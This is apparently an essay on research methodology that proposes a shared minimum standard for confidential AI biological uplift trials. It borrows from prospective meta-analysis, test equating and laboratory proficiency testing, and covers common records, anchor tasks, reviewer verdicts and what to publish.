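Researchers can go further and plan from the start to combine their trials. In a prospective meta-analysis, teams run separate trials but decide which trials to include, what to measure and how to analyse the data before anyone knows the results. This stops them from leaving out a trial because its result is inconvenient, or choosing the outcome on which the treatment looks best.

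One such project concerned how much oxygen to give babies born more than 12 weeks early. Five trials in different countries compared the same two target ranges for oxygen in the blood, and together enrolled almost 5,000 babies. Askie and colleagues combined the trials in 2018 and found no significant difference in the main outcome, death or major disability. But 19.9% of the babies in the lower range died, compared with 17.1% in the higher range. A difference of under 3 percentage points is easy to miss in a single trial of ordinary size.

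The treatment in these trials also changed partway through. Researchers found a fault in the oxygen monitors' calibration, and some of the trials switched to corrected software. In the British and Australian trials, among babies treated with the corrected monitors, significantly more died in the lower oxygen range than in the higher one (23.1% compared with 15.9%), a difference that had not appeared with the original software. The teams could see this because they knew which version each baby's monitor had used. An AI model that changes during a trial poses the same problem, and the team can handle it the same way if it records the versions.

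Small uplift trials could gain a lot from this approach. Suppose AI raises success at a task from 30% to 50%, and five companies each run a trial with 15 people per group. Each trial has a standard error of about 17.5 percentage points and only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference. If all five use the same task, type of control group and endpoint, they can combine their results without recruiting more people. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 8 points, which raises the chance of finding a significant difference to roughly 70%.

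Such a project can be done quickly and without giving anyone access to complete data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization coordinated a prospective meta-analysis of corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation. It used summary tables from the trial teams to combine seven trials with 1,703 critically ill patients, and was published in September 2020. The odds of death were about a third lower with the drugs. Five trials counted deaths at 28 days, one at 21 and one at 30, and the researchers judged these close enough to combine.

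### What carries over to uplift trials

CONSORT is the easiest to apply to uplift trials, because reporting who took part, who left and how the team counted them is useful whatever the treatment is. Core outcome sets and joint analyses need more adjustment.

A drug usually stays the same through years of testing, but AI models change much faster, sometimes within a single trial. Combining trials of different models gives an average effect that may not describe any of them, and the estimate is less precise than if every trial had tested the same model. If the true effect in the five-company example varied between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined standard error would rise from about 8 points to 9, and the chance of finding a significant difference would fall to about 60%.

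However, an agreement about endpoints can outlast any particular model, because how to define a novice, what the control group may use and how to count dropouts don't depend on which model a company tests. Teams could settle these questions once and then use the same rules to measure how uplift changes from model to model.

Tasks in a core set for uplift trials may not stay useful for as long as clinical measures do. A count of swollen joints is as useful now as it was in 1994, but a task that novices find hard with today's models may be easy with next year's. Details of a shared task may also leak into the training data for new models. The tasks would need to be replaced regularly, with some overlap between old and new ones so that results stay comparable.

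There have been only a handful of biological uplift trials, compared with hundreds of clinical trials for rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers therefore have little evidence on which endpoints work well, and a set chosen now would contain mistakes. Much of the evidence would also be missing if one large company refused to take part. On the other hand, far fewer people have to agree than in rheumatology, where researchers around the world had to be persuaded. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code assumed that its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

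AI companies have weaker reasons to cooperate than drug makers do. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't register in advance, and a drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted its evidence. An AI company publishes its own report and usually decides for itself whether a trial's result is good enough. The safety reports under the EU's code are the closest equivalent to the evidence a drug company gives a regulator, but the code doesn't require companies to run the same trial.

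Secrecy is the hardest difference between clinical and uplift trials to overcome. Anyone can read the questionnaires and joint counts used in arthritis trials, so outsiders can judge whether two trials measured the same thing. When uplift trials keep their tasks or rubrics secret, outsiders have to rely on someone who has seen the materials from both trials. The corticosteroid project suggests that a coordinator could combine results from tables of counts alone, but its researchers knew that a death meant the same thing in every trial. A coordinator for uplift trials would have to compare the tasks as well as the numbers to establish that each endpoint meant the same thing across trials.

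## A minimum shared standard for confidential trials

A coordinator can establish that two endpoints mean the same thing only if both teams hand over the same kinds of information. A minimum standard could have five parts:

- a common record of participants, conditions, stages and scoring;
- one dated definition of what the control group may use;
- one participant questionnaire;
- one anchor task, a harmless task that every team runs in the same way;
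- results for each group at each stage.

A reviewer with clearance to see confidential material would then compare two teams' records and decide whether their results are comparable.

Researchers have begun to ask for standards of this kind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines and warns that policymakers can't combine studies that use different definitions, outcome measures and analyses. According to the paper, even the meaning of "uplift" varies. RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The guidelines apply to every field, so a standard for biology would still have to settle who counts as a novice and which task the trials should have in common.

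The table separates what others have proposed from what is only an inference from the problems in earlier trials.

| Part | Published basis | Added by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Common record | Reporting criteria from McCaslin and colleagues | Fields for uplift trials; a blank field never counts as a match |
| Control definition | Control conventions suggested to Paskov and colleagues | A version date and a fixed list of resources |
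| Questionnaire | Background data recommended to McCaslin and colleagues | The same questions and experience bands for every team |
| Anchor task | Shared task libraries suggested to Paskov and colleagues | One task that every team must run |
| Results by stage | Step-by-step counts by Hong and colleagues | Counts go to the reviewer even if the team publishes nothing |
| Three verdicts | None | All of it |
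| Sorting by sensitivity | Tiered access and third-party statements | A separate decision for each field |

### The common record

The record would start with one sentence stating what the trial estimates, such as "This trial estimates the effect of offering model K, without safety filters, on whether adults with under 80 hours of laboratory practice complete task T within 16 hours, compared with the 2026 standard control." Readers can often see immediately that two trials differ by comparing these sentences.

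The remaining fields would hold the facts about participants, access, stages and scoring that make the sentence precise. Most should be multiple-choice or numeric, because free text would let a team write "novices" instead of giving participants' hours of practice.

Teams will leave some fields blank. Reviewers have to count a blank field as a difference between trials, because assuming that it matches would reward teams for omitting awkward facts.

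Each team would deposit the design half of its record before the trial starts, including the result that would change its decision about the model. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a company tells the British and American AI institutes in advance what would raise a model's risk level. One criterion is novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. After committing to that threshold, a company could not easily dismiss an uplift of 32 points.

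The results half would give the number of people in each group who attempted each stage, reached its milestone and succeeded. The reviewer should recalculate the team's main figures from these counts to catch mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code contain non-trivial coding errors. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code, and a confidential team could give its code to the reviewer instead.

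### One dated control group

A standard control group could follow the rules of the laboratory trial, which allowed ordinary online research but no AI and no help from other people.

The definition needs a date because the internet changes. McCaslin and colleagues mention that Anthropic has described a control group with "2023 level online resources", but nobody can fully return to the internet of 2023. A list of permitted sites and blocked tools would be easier to reproduce. A saved collection of pages would be even more stable, though participants would find less in it than on the live internet.

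Any fixed control will go out of date. Teams can add a third group with current AI, but small trials may not have the resources for one.

A cheaper option is to use the standard control only for the anchor task. If a company's control group uses an older AI model for the main task, those participants could first do the anchor task without AI. The company would keep the comparison it needs for its decision, and other teams would still see how its participants perform under standard conditions.

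When a new control definition replaces an old one, at least one trial should include a control group under each. If each group has 75 people and about half of them succeed, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 8 percentage points. One trial would therefore detect only a large difference, and several teams would have to pool their results to detect a smaller one.

### One participant questionnaire

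Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that it helps to collect participants' education, scientific background, AI experience and cognitive traits. Hong and colleagues' laboratory experience questionnaire, scored from 0 to 30, is a possible starting point. Bands of 0–3, 4–10 and 11–30 would have put roughly half of their participants in the lowest band. The standard should fix the bands in advance, because a team that sets them after seeing its results can make two groups look more alike than they are.

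Teams should sort participants into bands by reasoning as well as experience, using a test of reasoning they give before the trial. In the laboratory trial, reasoning predicted success at cell culture better than experience did.

Confidential trials should also state how participants are connected to the organisation running the trial. Some practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that practical constraints can push a team to use its own employees, or only people with a security clearance. An AI company's staff may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and people with clearances may know much more about the subject. Both groups could still count as novices if experience is measured in hours of laboratory practice.

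### One anchor task

Exam boards use a method called equating to compare people who took different tests. Suppose two classes take different 100-question exams that share 20 questions, called the anchor, and both classes average 65. On the anchor, the first class averages 14 and the second 12. The first class is therefore stronger, and its exam must have been harder, or it would have scored higher overall. If a lead of 2 points out of 20 corresponds to 10 out of 100, its exam was about 10 points harder.

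An anchor task, a harmless task that every team gives its control group, would help reviewers compare uplift trials. Suppose 20% of one team's controls passed a secret task and 40% of another's passed a different one. Without an anchor task, a reviewer can't tell whether the second task was easier or the second team's participants were more skilled. Both groups' results on the anchor task would give the reviewer some evidence about the participants.

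A single task shared across trials provides thin evidence for comparing groups, because it is like having only one question in common between two exams. Testing specialists commonly advise that shared questions make up at least a fifth of a long exam. One shared task can show that two groups differ, but it can't support a precise correction for the difference. A task with several separately scored steps would be better, as long as the steps test different skills.

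Teams would also need to run an anchor task under the same conditions, with the same equipment, time, number of attempts and wording of the instructions. In 1986, reading scores in a long-running US national assessment fell so sharply that researchers doubted the result. They later found that changes to the test booklets, including the order of questions and the time allowed, accounted for much of the drop, although many of the questions were the same.

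The pipetting test in the laboratory trial shows what a good anchor task needs. It was harmless, every participant took it and an instrument scored it. But it was too easy, since most people in both groups eventually passed. The typical successful participant still needed more attempts in the control group (eight) than in the AI group (five), and half of the control group had passed by about day 3, compared with day 2 for the AI group. A limit on attempts would have lowered the pass rates and probably shown more of the difference between the groups. Recording attempts and times would also help.

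A computer-based trial can't include pipetting, so it would need a written anchor task, such as planning a harmless experiment. Reviewers should compare anchor results only between trials of the same kind.

Companies could also prepare for a fixed task. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning, because it programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. An AI company could train its model on the anchor task, or do so by accident if the instructions leak onto the internet. The model would then seem more useful on the anchor task than on similar work.

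This would distort the AI group's result but not the control group's, which shows whether two teams' participants differ. A team could still distort the control group's result by recruiting people who had practised the task. One defence is to have the reviewer choose from several prepared versions of similar difficulty just before the trial. Another is to keep the anchor task out of release decisions, so that companies gain little by preparing for it.

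### Checking measurements with shared samples

Even if two teams run an identical task, one may measure success more generously. Medical laboratories deal with this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their answers with a reference value. A common score is:

*z* = (laboratory's result − reference value) / permitted standard deviation

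By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means that the laboratory should find out what went wrong. Suppose a sample contains 80% living cells and the permitted standard deviation is 3 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 88% has a *z* score of 2.7. In an uplift trial with a pass mark of 85%, that laboratory would pass samples that others fail.

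Teams could measure a few such samples before and after a trial to check whether an instrument has drifted. They could check graders in the same way, using shared sample plans.

People may take more care with a sample if they know it is a test. US rules require medical laboratories to treat proficiency-test samples like patients' samples and forbid sending them to another laboratory. Uplift teams could mix test samples with participants' samples so that staff don't know which is which.

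Shared checks can also spread errors. Organisers sometimes use the average of all the laboratories' answers as the reference value. If most laboratories use the same faulty method, an accurate answer from another laboratory will look wrong.

The same could happen with an anchor task or a standard control. Suppose five teams each choose their own method, and each method distorts the measured uplift by about 10 percentage points, in directions unrelated to one another. The average of the five results will typically be off by about 4.5 points. If all five teams use the same method, the average will be off by about 10 points, and the wrong result will look reliable because the teams agree.

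Organisers of proficiency tests reduce this risk by establishing the reference value independently, for example by preparing a sample with a known content, but no one can prepare a trial with a known uplift. As a partial substitute, one team could occasionally run the anchor task with a different scoring method or different equipment. If the measured uplift changes a lot, the standard method may be at fault.

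### Comparing two records

Each team completes its record. The reviewer recalculates the results, compares the records field by field, and marks each field as matching, different but adjustable, or different and not adjustable. The reviewer then bases the verdict on the worst mark.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantity | Every field that defines the estimand matches, or matches after the reviewer recalculates from the counts | One team reported a risk ratio and the other an odds ratio for the same endpoint |
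| Convertible under stated assumptions | A difference remains, but the records contain the data to adjust for it | The teams recruited different mixes of experience and reported results by band |
| Not comparable | A difference remains that nobody can adjust for, or an essential field is blank | One team scored written plans and the other physical work |

A verdict applies to a pair of results, not to whole trials. Two teams' results might be comparable on the anchor task but not on anything else. A verdict of "same quantity" doesn't mean that the estimates are precise or that they agree.

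The reviewer should compare the design fields before seeing any results, because someone who already knows that one result is alarming may look harder for reasons to set it aside. The laboratory trial set a precedent by having three people who did not know the group assignments decide which participants had met the attendance rule.

Consider two invented teams that each have 75 people per group and run the same anchor task:

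| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Control group passing | 30 of 75 (40%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| AI group passing | 45 of 75 (60%) | 69 of 75 (92%) |
| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Difference | 20 points | 12 points |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.88 |

Team A's uplift is larger when measured by the risk ratio or the difference, but team B's is larger when measured by the odds ratio. If each team had published only its most favourable measure, readers could have concluded that either team's uplift was larger.

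Neither ranking is reliable, even with 300 participants in total. Team B's odds ratio is 1.3 times team A's, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 4. Each trial gives fairly weak evidence that AI helped, with two-sided P values of about 0.01 for team A and 0.03 for team B. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but neither meets the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* sets for novel causal claims.

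The difference between the control groups is much clearer. It is 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The reviewer goes through the fields to look for a cause:

| Field | Finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Task, time and pass mark | Same version of the anchor task | Matches |
| Control group | Both used the 2026 standard control | Matches |
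| Dropouts | Team B's own report left them out, but its record includes them | Matches after recalculation |
| Summary measure | Different, but both teams supplied counts | Matches after recalculation |
| AI model | Different | Intended, since readers want to compare the models |
| Participants | Team B's had more laboratory experience | Different but adjustable, if there are results by band |

Suppose the results by band are as follows.

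| Experience | Team A, control | Team A, AI | Team B, control | Team B, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 of 60 (27%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| High | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 56 of 60 (93%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |

Controls with similar experience did equally well in both trials. Team B's control group did better overall because four fifths of its members were highly experienced, compared with one fifth of team A's.

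The reviewer can estimate what each team would have found with the same mix of people. If half the participants had low experience and half had high experience, the control group's success rate would be 60% in both trials. The AI group's would be 75% for team A, an uplift of 15 points, and 80% for team B, an uplift of 20 points. Team B would now be slightly ahead on all three measures.

The verdict is "convertible", assuming people in the same band are otherwise alike. The comparison also depends on the chosen mix of experience, because AI added more for people with low experience (23 points in team A's trial and 33 in team B's) than for people with high experience (7 in both). A reviewer interested in novices should use the low-band results rather than the half-and-half mix.

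The 5-point gap between the adjusted results has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance alone could explain it. Team B's result for novices is especially uncertain because each group had only 15 people with low experience. If the gap is real, it could come from team B's model or from a trait that the questionnaire missed. The comparison also covers only a harmless task.

The bands would explain none of the difference if team A's controls had passed 40% of the time in both bands and team B's 80%. Reasoning ability might explain some of it, but probably not all. Team B's controls would have six times the odds of success of team A's (4 compared with 0.67). In the laboratory trial, each standard deviation of reasoning ability was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture. If that held for the anchor task, team B's controls would have to be about 2.8 standard deviations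 ahead in reasoning ability to account for the whole difference, or about 40 points on a test with an average of 100. The reviewer should first check whether staff helped participants or whether some participants had seen the task before.

The anchor task says even less about the confidential tasks. Suppose 20% of team A's controls completed team A's secret task and 40% of team B's completed team B's. The estimated difficulty of team B's task depends on how much of its participants' advantage carries over from the anchor task:

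| Advantage that carries over | Estimated share of team A's controls who would complete team B's task |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Half, on a logarithmic scale | 21% |
| All | 10% |

Team B's task could therefore be easier than team A's, about as hard, or much harder. Unless other evidence shows which assumption is right, the two secret tasks should count as "not comparable".

### What to publish and what to withhold

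McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave sensitive details out of their public reports, give those details to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. For uplift trials, the statement could give the reviewer's verdict and list the fields it was based on. Deciding separately whether each field can be published would avoid keeping a whole record secret because of one sensitive item.

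| Part of the record | Could be public | Only for a cleared reviewer | Need not leave the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Entry rule; numbers in broad bands, if the groups are large | Each person's answers, without a name | Names and contact details |
| Conditions | Version of the control definition; hours, attempts and pay; checks for hidden AI use | Identity of an unreleased model; numbers of refusals | Full conversations with the model |
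| Stages | Which of the six stages the trial covered | Descriptions of the tasks; counts for each stage | Notebooks with operational details |
| Scoring | Version and number of points; agreement between graders | Rubric; raw readings | Participants' complete plans |
| Results | Counts for the anchor task; the verdict | Counts for the confidential tasks | Nothing further |

The reviewer may need to see material from the last column, for example to check whether graders followed the rubric. The team could show a sample of plans on its own premises without handing over copies.

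Teams should assign each field to a column before they see the results, because a choice made afterwards can hint at the results. If a company publishes its stage results whenever uplift is small and then withholds them once, readers will guess that uplift was large.

Replacing stage names with letters does little to conceal the stages. Suppose a team reports that AI helped most at "stage D", and that 75 people attempted stage A, 75 attempted B, 41 attempted C and 14 attempted D. The falling numbers suggest the order of the stages, even if the letters are shuffled, and readers who know how such work usually proceeds can guess what D is. Success rates can also identify a stage, because readers can compare them with the rates the laboratory trial published for several kinds of task. If only some stages are sensitive, a team could combine them with others before publishing, but the safest choice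 is to give stage results only to the reviewer.

Results for small groups can reveal how a particular person did. If a team reports that 7 of its 10 experts passed, and that 7 of the 9 who were not virologists passed, anyone can work out that the one virologist failed, and colleagues may know who that was. Statistical agencies often withhold small counts for this reason. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, bars researchers from publishing counts of 1 to 10 patients. Researchers may also have to withhold a second count so that nobody can find the first by subtraction.

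Larger groups don't always solve the problem. If all 12 people in an experience band failed, anyone who knows a friend was in that band knows the friend failed. Many planning trials have about 10 people per group, so under a rule like Medicare's they could publish almost nothing by experience band. The reviewer would still need those results, because without them the comparison between teams A and B would have ended with an unexplained gap between their control groups.

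Companies would also have to trust the reviewer. In the laboratory trial, two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, and the team consulted them about the design, but they had no authority over it. Similarly, a company that pays for reviews could be allowed to point out factual errors in a draft verdict but not to change the verdict.

### A small core with free additions

The broadest objection to a shared standard is that varied study designs reveal more than repeated ones. Paskov and colleagues argue that policy should rest on several studies with complementary designs. One of their interviewees noted that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on others. METR similarly noted that the laboratory trial directly tested only one threat. Studying whether AI helps teams of experts with novel designs would require new methods, which researchers should start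 piloting now. If every team spent its budget on the same standard trial, nobody would develop those methods.

People usually propose keeping the shared core small and letting teams add whatever they like. In the laboratory trial, two sessions for an anchor task would have taken 8 of 156 hours, or about 5% of participants' time. This would probably have added little to the trial's cost, since METR reports that most of its costs were fixed. A two-hour written task is harder to justify in a 16-hour planning trial, where it would take an eighth of the time. A shorter task would leave more time for the rest of the trial but distinguish less well between groups.

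This reply answers the objection about variety well, because teams can still choose their main task, participants and extra comparison groups. It answers the concern about shared errors less well, because optional additions expose a flaw in the core only if a team tests the same thing in two ways. Teams under time pressure have little reason to do that, so a coordinator would have to ask for such checks and probably pay for them.

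The core set of fields may also grow. People will propose another field after each new problem, and busy teams fill in long records badly. A sensible rule would be to add a field only if it would have changed the conclusion of a past comparison.

Issuing the standard in dated versions deals with outdated controls and leaked tasks, but each new version makes comparison with older trials harder. At the rate METR proposes, about two in-depth trials a year, a one-year version would cover only about two trials and a three-year version about six. AI models change a lot in three years, but this matters less for the control group, which does the anchor task without them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the questionnaire and the anchor task for about three years and review the control definition every year, changing it only when participants can no longer follow it as written.
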